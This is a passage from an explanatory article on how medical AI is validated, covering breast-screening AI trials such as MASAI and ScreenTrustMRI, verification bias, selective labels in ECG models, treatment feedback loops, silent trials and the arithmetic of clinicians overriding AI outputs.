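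This kind of validation is expensive. The trial needed a second set of photographs, certified photographers, drops to widen the pupils and a central reading service. The maker, IDx, paid for it, and an outside company locked the software and held the results so that IDx couldn't alter either. Even so, 40 people never got a complete reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the AI had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%. Other studies with missing reference results could easily report the same worst case.

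The stronger test still didn't show whether the patients the AI flagged kept more of their sight. It also didn't properly test the AI on other eye diseases. The AI didn't flag 13 people with signs that can accompany macular degeneration, but the trial wasn't designed to judge it on those signs.

### MRI after a normal mammogram

In breast screening, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds more tumours than mammography. It also takes more resources, so Swedish screening can't offer it to everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used an AI to decide who should be offered an MRI scan after radiologists had judged their mammograms clear.

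*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI built from three models. One detects signs of cancer, another estimates the woman's risk over the next five years, and the third estimates how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour. The AI scored the mammograms of 59,354 women and put 4,103 of them (6.9%) in its top category. About a third of the invited women joined the trial, and the researchers assigned half of those to MRI.

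MRI detected 36 cancers in the 559 women scanned, or 64 per 1,000 scans. DENSE, a Dutch trial that chose women for MRI because they had extremely dense breasts, found 16.5 per 1,000. Radiologists had missed all 36 Swedish cancers, though some may have been detectable. Salim and colleagues say that some of the mammograms show subtle signs in hindsight, and they planned a separate study of whether radiologists could have acted on them.

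The researchers assumed that an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram. At 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, each cancer costs about as much to find as in ordinary screening. Scanning everyone would be far less efficient, so women with lower scores didn't get an MRI. The trial can therefore show how often a high score was right, but estimating how many cancers the AI failed to flag would require statistical corrections for the women who weren't scanned.

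The trial's main results came out in the *Lancet* in late 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that high-scoring women who had MRI had less than a fifth of the comparison group's rate of "early detection failure". The original plan was to count interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes, over 27 months. The result is good evidence that MRI helps the women the AI selects. It doesn't test whether the AI selects them better than breast density would, because the comparison group also had high AI scores. The comparison with DENSE is between two trials in different countries.

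### Tissue, and the dispute about early cancer

Doctors usually treat a biopsy as the definitive test for cancer. It requires a needle or an operation, so they take one only from people who already have a suspicious finding. The sample also has to come from the right spot. In ScreenTrustMRI, MRI showed suspicious areas in 95 women, but doctors could biopsy only 71 of them. They couldn't find the area again in the other 24, mostly because it didn't show on ultrasound. Salim and colleagues recorded these 24 cases as incomplete rather than benign.

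Even a good sample may not settle whether a diagnosis is correct. Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019 that cancer diagnosis has no gold standard, because pathologists often disagree about early cancers. Patients need to know how a growth will behave over the coming years, but pathologists judge how its cells look now. Software trained on pathologists' labels will apply their idea of cancer faster and more consistently, but it won't make that idea more correct. If the software also finds more early cancers, some of those cancers may be overdiagnosed. Adamson and Welch suggested that algorithms should treat disagreement among pathologists as a separate category between cancer and not cancer.

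Some researchers validate an AI by examining the extra cancers it finds. The Swedish trial MASAI compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the usual reading by two radiologists, and confirmed cancers through pathology. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, which was almost the same size. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. The in situ cancers most likely to be harmless are the low-grade ones in the milk ducts, and each group had three. The expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

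That reading is plausible, but some of the same data are less reassuring. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the grade that looks least aggressive. Nine of the extra in situ cancers were of intermediate grade, and Hernström and colleagues accept that these could add to overdiagnosis. Grading also relies on pathologists' judgement of how cells look, so citing grades can't fully rebut an argument that this judgement is the problem.

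The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* argues that AI can reduce over-detection. It cites the Danish screening programme, where the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 22.6% to 33.6% after the programme began using AI alongside human readers. Fewer women were recalled needlessly, which is a benefit, but this measure counts every cancer found as a success, including those that would never have caused harm.

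Later patient outcomes are more convincing evidence. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* reports that offering MRI in the DENSE trial halved interval cancers, from 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 women. At least some of the cancers that MRI found would therefore have gone on to cause symptoms. The fivefold difference in ScreenTrustMRI supports the same conclusion.

The number of cancers MRI found does not show how many would have caused harm. Among women in DENSE who accepted the offer of MRI, the estimated interval cancer rate was 0.8 per 1,000, against 5.1 for comparable women without MRI. That is about 4 fewer interval cancers for every 16.5 cancers found by MRI. The other 12 or so might have appeared at a later screening, years later, or never.

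A second round of MRI in DENSE found only 5.8 cancers per 1,000 scans. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* cites this as evidence that the first round had already found the cancers that mattered. However, the rate would also drop if the first round had found slow-growing tumours that had built up over many years, some of which could have been harmless.

Adamson and Welch's argument means that a biopsy alone can't show that finding more cancers is better for patients. It doesn't show that most cancers found by AI are overdiagnosed, and there is good evidence against that claim.

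### The patient's later course

Waiting to see what happens to a patient avoids much of this, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone could see in the original scan. REDMOD's developers therefore used scans from people who later received a cancer diagnosis. This approach takes time and requires complete records. MASAI began in April 2021, enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and reported its interval cancers in January 2026, so its result applies to a version of the software that was nearly five years old by then.

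Follow-up can't show whether a cancer diagnosed later already existed at the time of the scan. Treatment can also hide the outcome, so follow-up works best for people whose scans nobody acted on.

Validating software against follow-up can lead to a different choice of models than validating it against an immediate test. The ScreenTrustMRI software combines three models, which score risk, hidden tumours and signs of cancer. When researchers first evaluated it with three years of follow-up, the model for signs of cancer did about as well alone as all three together. In the trial itself, which used MRI soon after the mammogram to check for cancer, 16 of the 36 women with cancer had a higher score for risk or for hidden tumours than for signs of cancer. Salim and colleagues concluded that all three models were worth keeping, though a team with only the follow-up data might reasonably have dropped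 two of them.

### How a randomised trial judges a way of working

Researchers can test an AI in a randomised trial without knowing whether any particular output was right. They randomly assign patients to two groups, so the groups are alike on average, including in the number of tumours nobody can see. Clinicians use the AI in one group and work as usual in the other, and the researchers compare what happens to the patients. If the AI leads radiologists to miss more cancers, more patients in the AI group will later develop symptoms.

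MASAI did this within the Swedish screening programme, using Transpara, the AI tool from the UCLA study. One radiologist read each mammogram that Transpara scored up to 9, and two read each one with the top score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the images before switching on the AI's marks. They were also told to recall women in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they made every final decision themselves.

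The software failed to process a few hundred mammograms, so two radiologists read them as usual. The researchers still counted those women in the AI group. This is sensible, since the software will also fail on some mammograms in hospitals that adopt it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Lancet*) reports the trial's main result. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women and left 19 of them out of the analysis. The table combines these results with the counts from Hernström and colleagues and the interval cancer numbers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

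| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested for non-inferiority, meaning that a new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Here the margin was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with the old method, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could plausibly be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. Since 18% is below the 20% margin, the trial narrowly established non-inferiority.

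The study did not prove a reduction in interval cancers, because the 12% difference amounts to 11 women and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Much of the coverage obscured this. For instance, Hall (2026) wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 20 mm (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

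The clearest gain was that radiologists did 44% fewer readings, while the rate of false alarms hardly changed. For a health service short of radiologists, similar safety with that much less reading is already a good reason to adopt the method.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Suppose all 76 extra cancers were harmless and the AI prevented no interval cancers. The AI group would then have 338 cancers found at screening and 93 interval cancers, and its sensitivity would still rise from 73.8% to 78.4%. Most of the observed improvement could therefore appear without any benefit to patients. This extreme case is unlikely, given the kinds of cancer involved, but it can't be ruled out from sensitivity alone.

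The next screening round would be a better test. By the end of the two-year follow-up, 420 cancers had been diagnosed in the AI group and 355 in the other group. The other group should catch up over the following years if AI simply found the extra 65 earlier, but part of the gap will remain if some were overdiagnosed. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, plans to study the next round. The comparison will become harder to interpret if women in the other group also start receiving AI-supported screening, which Lund University says many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce.

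MASAI's published results don't include deaths from breast cancer, so whether the AI saves lives remains unknown. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out that the trial tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and didn't evaluate long-term outcomes.

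Clinicians also can't tell from an average which outputs to trust. Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the AI's extra-high-risk category, so they overruled its advice for about 400 of 655. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need to make the final decision to keep false alarms down. That may be right, but the recall figures don't show how many of the 400 had a cancer that the AI had detected and the radiologists couldn't see. Lång's team is now reviewing the interval cancers to find out which ones were visible in retrospect.

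An average can also hide worse results for some patients. AI-supported reading found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, and an earlier study found no sign that the AI gives such cancers lower scores. A trial would have to be enormous to answer this question for every type of cancer.

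MASAI tested radiologists and software working together under particular rules, and that combination changed during the trial. Screening found 20% more cancers in the AI group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more across the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become better at using the AI, or trusted it more after seeing its flags confirmed.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that compared readings with and without AI on the same mammograms. One radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about 2% fewer. Both results counted as non-inferior. In a Korean study called AI-STREAM, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%. The review pools these two studies with MASAI but advises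 against using the pooled figure, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions. American hospitals also normally use a single reader, so they can't assume that the same software would give them MASAI's results.

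## What happens when the true answer comes late, or only for some patients?

A randomised trial like MASAI can compare two ways of working without establishing whether any single output was right, but a study of the software's own accuracy has to check each output against the patient's actual condition. For cancer, that condition may not be known for years, and it may never be known for patients who aren't tested. Treatment may also change the outcome the software predicted.

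### False alarms that came true

A delayed label is a true answer that becomes known only long after someone used the AI's output. It can show that an apparent false alarm was correct. In *AI as an independent second reader*, van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) ran the AI system Transpara on 42,236 Dutch screening mammograms taken between 2016 and 2018, which radiologists had already read in the usual way. They then looked up the women in the national cancer registry. Nobody acted on the AI's output, so it couldn't affect treatment.

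The registry linked 580 of the mammograms to a cancer. Radiologists had found 291 of these cancers at screening. Another 102 were interval cancers, and 187 were found later. The researchers simulated a system in which one radiologist and the AI each read every mammogram. It would have recalled 2,112 women, 70% more than the 1,244 whom two radiologists recalled.

At the time, 1,830 of those 2,112 recalls would have looked like false alarms. Over the next four years or so, 67 of the 1,830 were followed by a cancer diagnosis. Radboudumc, the hospital that led the study, quotes Suzanne van Winkel as saying that when the AI flags a tumour radiologists don't recognise, the tumour "often" appears in a later scan. But 67 is less than 4% of 1,830, so nearly all the apparent false alarms remained false alarms. The flags did have some predictive value, since only about 0.6% of the women neither reader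 flagged were later diagnosed with cancer.

The later cancers that the AI flagged were serious. Allegretto, in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*, reports that 57 of 61 (93%) were invasive, against 194 of the 291 (67%) found at screening. According to *AI strengthens population breast screening*, nearly 28% were larger than 20 mm, against about 11% of those found by radiologists. Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection*, mistakenly gives the gap of roughly 27 percentage points between the two invasive rates as the share that were invasive.

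Van Winkel and her colleagues take these figures as a sign that the AI picks out cancers that matter. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cancer that is found as a lump between screenings, or that has had two more years to grow, will usually be larger and more invasive than one found at screening. Comparing the later cancers that the AI flagged with those it didn't would be more informative.

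### How the waiting time changes the score

The length of follow-up can even determine which reader appears better. The table shows the sensitivity of each way of reading the Dutch mammograms, depending on which cancers the researchers count. The bottom row gives the published results. The other rows follow from the published counts and the shares of interval and later cancers that Hall reports.

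| Cancers counted | One radiologist | AI alone | Two radiologists | One radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those found at screening (291) | 90% | 76% | 100% | 97% |
| Also interval cancers (393) | 68% | 63% | 75% | 79% |
| Also later cancers (580) | 47% | 49% | 52% | 60% |

In the top row, the two radiologists score 100% because only the cancers they found are counted. The AI alone looks much worse than one radiologist in that row but slightly better in the bottom row, even though the software and the mammograms are the same.

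A Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, followed women for 24 months and found a sensitivity of 73.9% for two radiologists, close to the 75% in the middle row. The published Dutch figure is 52%, but the two figures differ mainly because of how long the researchers waited, so the gap doesn't show that Dutch radiologists are much worse. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* set its minimum follow-up at only 200 days. That is long enough to count recalls and the cancers found at screening, its main outcomes, but too short to catch most interval cancers.

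No waiting time gives a fully correct sensitivity figure. The Dutch researchers argue, in a passage that Allegretto quotes, that the usual figures "provide an overly optimistic view" of what mammography can detect. A four-year figure is too pessimistic, since it counts a tumour that began to grow in 2018 as missed in 2016. It also biases comparisons between readers, because software that partly estimates a woman's risk will get credit for flagging tumours that did not yet exist.

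### Why a later cancer doesn't prove the flag was right

In the UCLA study, the AI flagged most of the mammograms with invisible cancers but rarely marked the cancer itself. So before researchers count a flag as correct because a cancer was found later, they have to check whether the cancer appeared where the AI had put its mark.

In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) did this for Norwegian women whose cancer was found at screening and who had two earlier mammograms. They ran two AI models and selected women whose score was in the top tenth in both earlier rounds. The table shows how often the AI marked the right place in at least one of the two standard views.

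| | Four years before diagnosis | Two years before diagnosis | At diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model (43 women) | 61% | 81% | 98% |
| Research model (47 women) | 57% | 75% | 94% |

The rising percentages suggest that the models were often tracking a real change in the tissue. In most of the correctly marked mammograms from four years earlier, radiologists who knew where the cancer would appear still found nothing, or only non-specific signs. But about four in ten of the earliest flags marked a different place from where the cancer later appeared, even though all of the women developed cancer.

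A mark that matches the cancer's location in only one view is also weaker evidence than a match in both. The earlier Norwegian review, *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, counted 93 of 120 interval cancers as located by the AI, but the AI's marks matched the location in both views for only 26.

Results from routine American practice are less encouraging. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed 24,427 mammograms at Johns Hopkins, where radiologists were using Transpara. Of the 18 interval cancers in the study, 10 had received an intermediate or elevated score. About 38% of the mammograms without cancer had also scored in that range, so about seven of the 18 would be expected to do so by chance. The AI had marked the actual cancer in only three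 cases.

Waiting can also show that a flag was wrong. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed 120 mammograms that two models had scored in the top 5%, but that were not followed by cancer for up to six years. About 70% of the marks were on calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often harmless. When the radiologists could compare the image with the woman's older mammograms, they judged 93% to be clearly negative, against 58% when they couldn't. They knew that none of these women had cancer, which must have made them more confident. Still, older images may settle some disputed flags without years of waiting.

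### When mostly the flagged patients get tested

Nine of the 18 interval cancers at Johns Hopkins were found because women at high risk were having extra MRI scans. Other women may have had similar tumours that nobody looked for. This selective verification can make an AI look far more sensitive than it is.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. The AI flags 80 of the people with cancer and 495 of those without it. Doctors test everyone the AI flags, plus a random 5% of the rest.

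| | Flagged, all tested | Not flagged, tested | Not flagged, not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 1 | 19 |
| No cancer | 495 | 470 | 8,935 |

Researchers who analyse only the tested people see 81 cancers, of which the AI flagged 80, so they report a sensitivity of 99% when the true figure is 80%. They also report a specificity of 49% when the true figure is 95%, because they see all the false alarms but only a twentieth of the people the AI correctly did not flag.

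The standard correction, inverse probability weighting, weights each tested person by one divided by their chance of being tested. A flagged person was certain to be tested and counts once, while a tested person who wasn't flagged had a one in twenty chance and counts as 20 people. The one missed cancer in the sample therefore counts as 20, and the estimated sensitivity is 80 out of 100, which is correct.

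But the estimate depends almost entirely on that one patient. There are 20 missed cancers, and each has a 5% chance of landing in the audit sample, so the number found will vary by luck:

| Missed cancers in the sample | How often this happens | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 100% |
| One | 38% | 80% |
| Two | 19% | 67% |
| Three or more | 8% | 57% or less |

More than a third of the time, the audit would find no missed cancers and the AI would appear perfect. The programme would have to test about 4,700 unflagged people to expect ten missed cancers in the sample instead of one. Even then, the estimate would be off by more than five percentage points about a fifth of the time.

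Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, showed that corrected estimates of a test's accuracy can be very imprecise when only some patients have the definitive test. In their example of 500 patients, changing the number of missed cancers in the sample from two to one raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which one in ten had the definitive test. The true area under the curve was 0.75, but most corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of about 100 patients who all had the definitive test would have been as precise.

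Published research had the same fragility. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no missed cases among the women tested, and a single one would have reduced the sensitivity to 70%. In a study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, one extra cancer among some 2,300 men with low results would have lowered the area under the curve from 0.86 to 0.78. Cronin and Vickers estimate that such a group would contain well over 100 cancers, based on another trial that took biopsies regardless of PSA level.

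Ordinary confidence intervals don't fix this. One common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the patients in the study. If the study contains no missed cancers, none of the new samples will either, so the interval can't reflect the uncertainty.

Weighting also works only if the weights are correct. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* explains that the usual methods assume that whether a patient gets the definitive test depends on the first test's result. In practice, doctors also test unflagged patients because they feel a lump or because the patient has a worrying family history, and such patients are more likely to have cancer. Researchers who treat these patients as typical of all unflagged patients will overestimate the number of misses. Choosing the audit sample at random prevents this.

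A cervical screening study in India used such a random sample. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* describes a cohort of 2,331 women who each had three screening tests. The researchers referred a random selection of the women with negative results for the same closer examination as women with positive results. Of the 781 women who attended the examination, 670 accepted a biopsy and had a usable result. The researchers weighted these 670 to represent the whole cohort, using a separate weight for each combination of test results. Random selection kept doctors' hunches from biasing which women with negative results were referred, but women's decisions to stay away or refuse the biopsy could still bias the results.

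### When doctors' past decisions shape the training data

Selective verification does more damage when software also learns from the tested patients. Doctors confirm a blocked heart artery by catheterisation, which involves passing a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels. They do this only when a patient worries them, so the records contain a definite answer only for those patients. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied this problem in emergency departments. They couldn't see whether untested patients had blockages, so they looked at whether those patients later had serious heart problems.

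Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that a model trained on tested patients can rank untested patients the wrong way round. Some kinds of acute coronary disease, in which blood flow to the heart suddenly drops, show up clearly on an ECG. Unstable angina, a type that doesn't cause measurable damage to the heart muscle, may leave the ECG looking normal. A doctor will usually send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else, such as the patient's symptoms, is alarming. Invented numbers show what the model then learns:

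| | Share ill among tested patients | Share ill among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 18 of 40 (45%) | 2 of 960 (0.2%) |
| Suspicious ECG | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

A model trained on the tested patients in the left-hand column will correctly learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk in that group. If a hospital then uses the model on everyone else, it will rate the lowest-risk patients as the highest-risk. A cardiologist who disagreed with the model about these patients would be right, but the accuracy figures from tested patients would support the model.

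The real results followed this pattern. Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on catheterised patients at an American hospital to predict who would get a stent or bypass operation within ten days. Among catheterised patients, the models had an area under the curve between 0.74 and 0.77. The researchers then used the models to predict which untested patients would have a major cardiac event within 30 days. The area under the curve fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

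They also trained separate models for different kinds of disease on data from a Chinese hospital. The models for three types of heart attack scored between 0.68 and 0.71 among the untested American patients, while the model for unstable angina scored 0.31. Of the tenth of patients whom the unstable angina model rated lowest, 34.3% had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of those it rated highest.

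The change of outcome may explain some of the drop in the three American models. Doctors are more likely to operate on patients who are fit enough for surgery, whereas frail patients are more likely to die. A model that had learned to recognise fitness would therefore do well on the first outcome and badly on the second. But this doesn't easily explain why the heart attack models kept working on the same untested patients.

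In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues found that the reversal needed both selective testing and disease that the ECG couldn't show. Weighting based only on the ECG didn't prevent the reversal. Weighting helped when it used everything that had influenced the decision to test, but hospital records rarely capture everything a doctor noticed. The researchers recommend training models on conditions that the input can reveal and checking the models on patients who were never tested.

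### When treatment changes the outcome

Even complete and prompt follow-up can mislead if doctors act on the prediction. Suppose an alert flags 100 hospital patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100, which prevents deterioration in half of the 40. The records then show that 20 patients deteriorated, so the alert appears to have been correct for 20% of the patients it flagged instead of 40%. If treatment had prevented all 40 cases, the alert would appear to have been wrong every time.

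Retraining on these records can then make things worse. The records show that patients of this kind usually do well, but not that the alert was the reason, so the retrained model may stop flagging them.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues, whose radiotherapy example showed a harmful model appearing to improve, worked out when a change in accuracy means benefit or harm. They considered a simple case in which doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and the model now divides patients into two groups and changes the treatment of one of them. The area under the curve can then rise or fall for good or bad reasons:

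| What doctors change because of the model | If the area under the curve rises | If it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Start treating high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Stop treating low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Start treating patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Stop treating patients with a poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |

Most alerts belong in the top row. If doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients become harder to tell apart from everyone else, so accuracy falls. A hospital that switched off every alert whose accuracy was falling would switch off some that were saving lives. The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that a hospital treats either everyone or no one. Hospitals seldom do either, so the table is more useful as a warning than as a way to judge a real system.

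Calibration, another common measure, has the same weakness. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk go on to have the event. If doctors then treat those patients successfully, fewer than 30% will have it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that stays perfectly calibrated after hospitals start using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the treatment has no effect on those whose care changed.

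A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that determines who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model excludes patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, more of them die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, nobody will notice, because none of them receive it.

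*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also counts predictions as self-fulfilling when they change only how the outcome comes about, as when doctors withdraw life support from a coma patient who would have died anyway.

### When an alert repeats what the doctor already suspects

A model that uses a patient's electronic record to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may use the fact that a doctor has ordered a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. The doctor ordered the test because they already suspected an infection, so the model can predict sepsis accurately by repeating the doctor's suspicion.

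Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 80 of them beforehand. If doctors had already ordered blood cultures or antibiotics for 60 of the 80, the alert gave them new information about only 20. The model's sensitivity would be 80% overall but only 50% among the 40 patients in whom no doctor yet suspected infection. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs the second figure. To calculate it, evaluators should count only the alerts that came before the record first shows that a doctor suspected infection.

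An alert that only flags what the doctor already suspects may also seem more trustworthy than it is. The doctor repeatedly sees it match their judgement but learns little about how it performs when they suspect nothing.

### Running the software silently

In a silent trial, the software analyses current patients, but nobody caring for them sees its output. EchoNext's developers did this with more than 84,000 patients. Because the output can't change anyone's treatment, it can't prevent the outcomes it predicts or cause them. Researchers can also compare the time of each hidden alert with when a doctor first suspected the problem.

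A silent trial hides the AI's output from doctors so that it can't affect care. But doctors still treat patients on their own judgement, and patients who go untested still have no definite answer. The trial also can't show whether doctors would do anything useful with the AI's alerts.

A silent trial raises an ethical problem when the software flags someone who may have a treatable disease. If researchers tell the patient's doctor, the trial is no longer silent, but if they say nothing, the patient may be harmed. Researchers could agree beforehand on a level of risk at which an independent clinician will step in, and analyse those patients separately. Running the software on old records, as van Winkel and her colleagues did, mostly avoids the dilemma because the patients' outcomes have already happened.

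### Withholding some alerts at random

A hospital can learn more by having a computer randomly show or hide each alert. Suppose the alert from the earlier example goes off for 1,000 patients and the computer hides half of the alerts. Of the 500 patients with a hidden alert, 200 (40%) deteriorate, compared with 100 (20%) of the 500 whose doctors see the alert. The 40% rate shows how often the prediction comes true under ordinary care, and the 20-point difference between the groups shows how much the alert reduces deterioration.

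Doctors who see some of the alerts may start to recognise similar patients without them, which would make the alerts look less useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model, then compares the two groups' patient outcomes. They prefer this to comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces the model, because other things may change at the same time.

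Withholding alerts is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether they help. Once a trial has shown that they do, hiding an alert puts the patient at greater risk. If the hospital in this example kept hiding 10% of its alerts to monitor their accuracy, about 20 more patients would deteriorate for every 1,000 alerts. Most ethics committees would probably reject that for a life-threatening condition, but they might accept it if the alert only prevented minor complications, or if the software had changed so much that its benefit was uncertain again.

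The method also works best when the answer comes quickly. A hospital can learn within days whether a patient with a hidden sepsis alert deteriorated. For a hidden pancreatic cancer flag, the answer might take three years, and by then a treatable cancer could have become incurable.

### Testing a random sample of unflagged patients

Silent trials and withheld alerts do not show what the software missed in patients whom nobody tests. To find those errors, doctors have to test a random sample of unflagged patients, but Cronin and Vickers warn that people with no sign of disease would then undergo unnecessary procedures, with possible complications.

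How much this matters depends on the test. An ultrasound scan of the heart carries little risk, so an audit of EchoNext's unflagged patients would mainly take money and time. Catheterisation and taking a tissue sample from the pancreas are both invasive. In the earlier pancreas example, a 5% audit would mean investigating about 400 unflagged people to find one or two of the 27 missed cancers, and the investigation might still miss them.

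An audit can find more missed cancers with the same number of tests if it includes a larger share of the patients whose scores fall just below the threshold. Weighting can still correct for this uneven sampling if the programme selects patients at random within each score range and records their chances of selection. The audit should also include some patients with the lowest scores, or it will never discover a kind of cancer that the software consistently rates as harmless.

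Hardly any of this is possible for predictions that lead doctors to withdraw life support. A hospital can't randomly continue or stop life support to check a model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors kept treating despite a predicted poor outcome. But doctors may have continued treatment because they noticed a reason for hope that wasn't in the model's data. If so, those patients' outcomes would make the model look too pessimistic about the patients whose treatment stopped.

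## Can clinicians catch and override the errors?

Clinicians override a model when they act against its output, for example by continuing to treat a patient whose case the model predicts is hopeless. An override can correct an error, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Hospitals that rely on clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes assume that overrides will correct more errors than they add.

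### The arithmetic of an override

The effect is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a heart sound is normal. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *w* the share of its wrong outputs that clinicians override, and *r* the share of its right outputs that they override. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one, and the reverse. So:

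change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*w* − *ar*

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and clinicians override 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. In 2,000 cases, the AI gives 1,900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The clinicians correct 40 of the wrong answers but replace 95 of the right ones with wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 92.25%.

These clinicians are quite skilled, since they are eight times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. But because the AI is right 95% of the time, they would need to be 19 times as likely for their overrides to correct as many errors as they introduce. If the AI were right 80% of the time, four times would be enough.

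When an error is undetectable, clinicians cannot tell a wrong output from a right one, so they override both at the same rate (*w* = *r*). Accuracy then changes by *r*(1 − 2*a*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy. This change is negative whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, overriding 5% of its outputs would lower accuracy to 90.5%.

However, accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and an AI that is usually right can still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. In the earlier pancreas example, REDMOD classified 81% of the 10,000 patients correctly, but less than 4% of its flags were right. A radiologist who dismissed every flag would raise accuracy to 99% but miss all 73 cancers that REDMOD had found. Because there were 1,871 false alarms for those 73 cancers, dismissing every flag makes sense only if missing a cancer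 is less than about 26 times as bad as investigating a healthy person.

### Errors that participants could hear

Clinicians also let through errors that they are able to detect. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 18 final-year medical students and 30 doctors with widely varying experience to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and for none of the last ten.

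Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants could be right only by overriding it, which they did 58% of the time. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten, so participants did worse than the AI they were supervising. To score 81%, they must have overridden between about 10% and 21% of its correct outputs, depending on how they handled the one wrong output.

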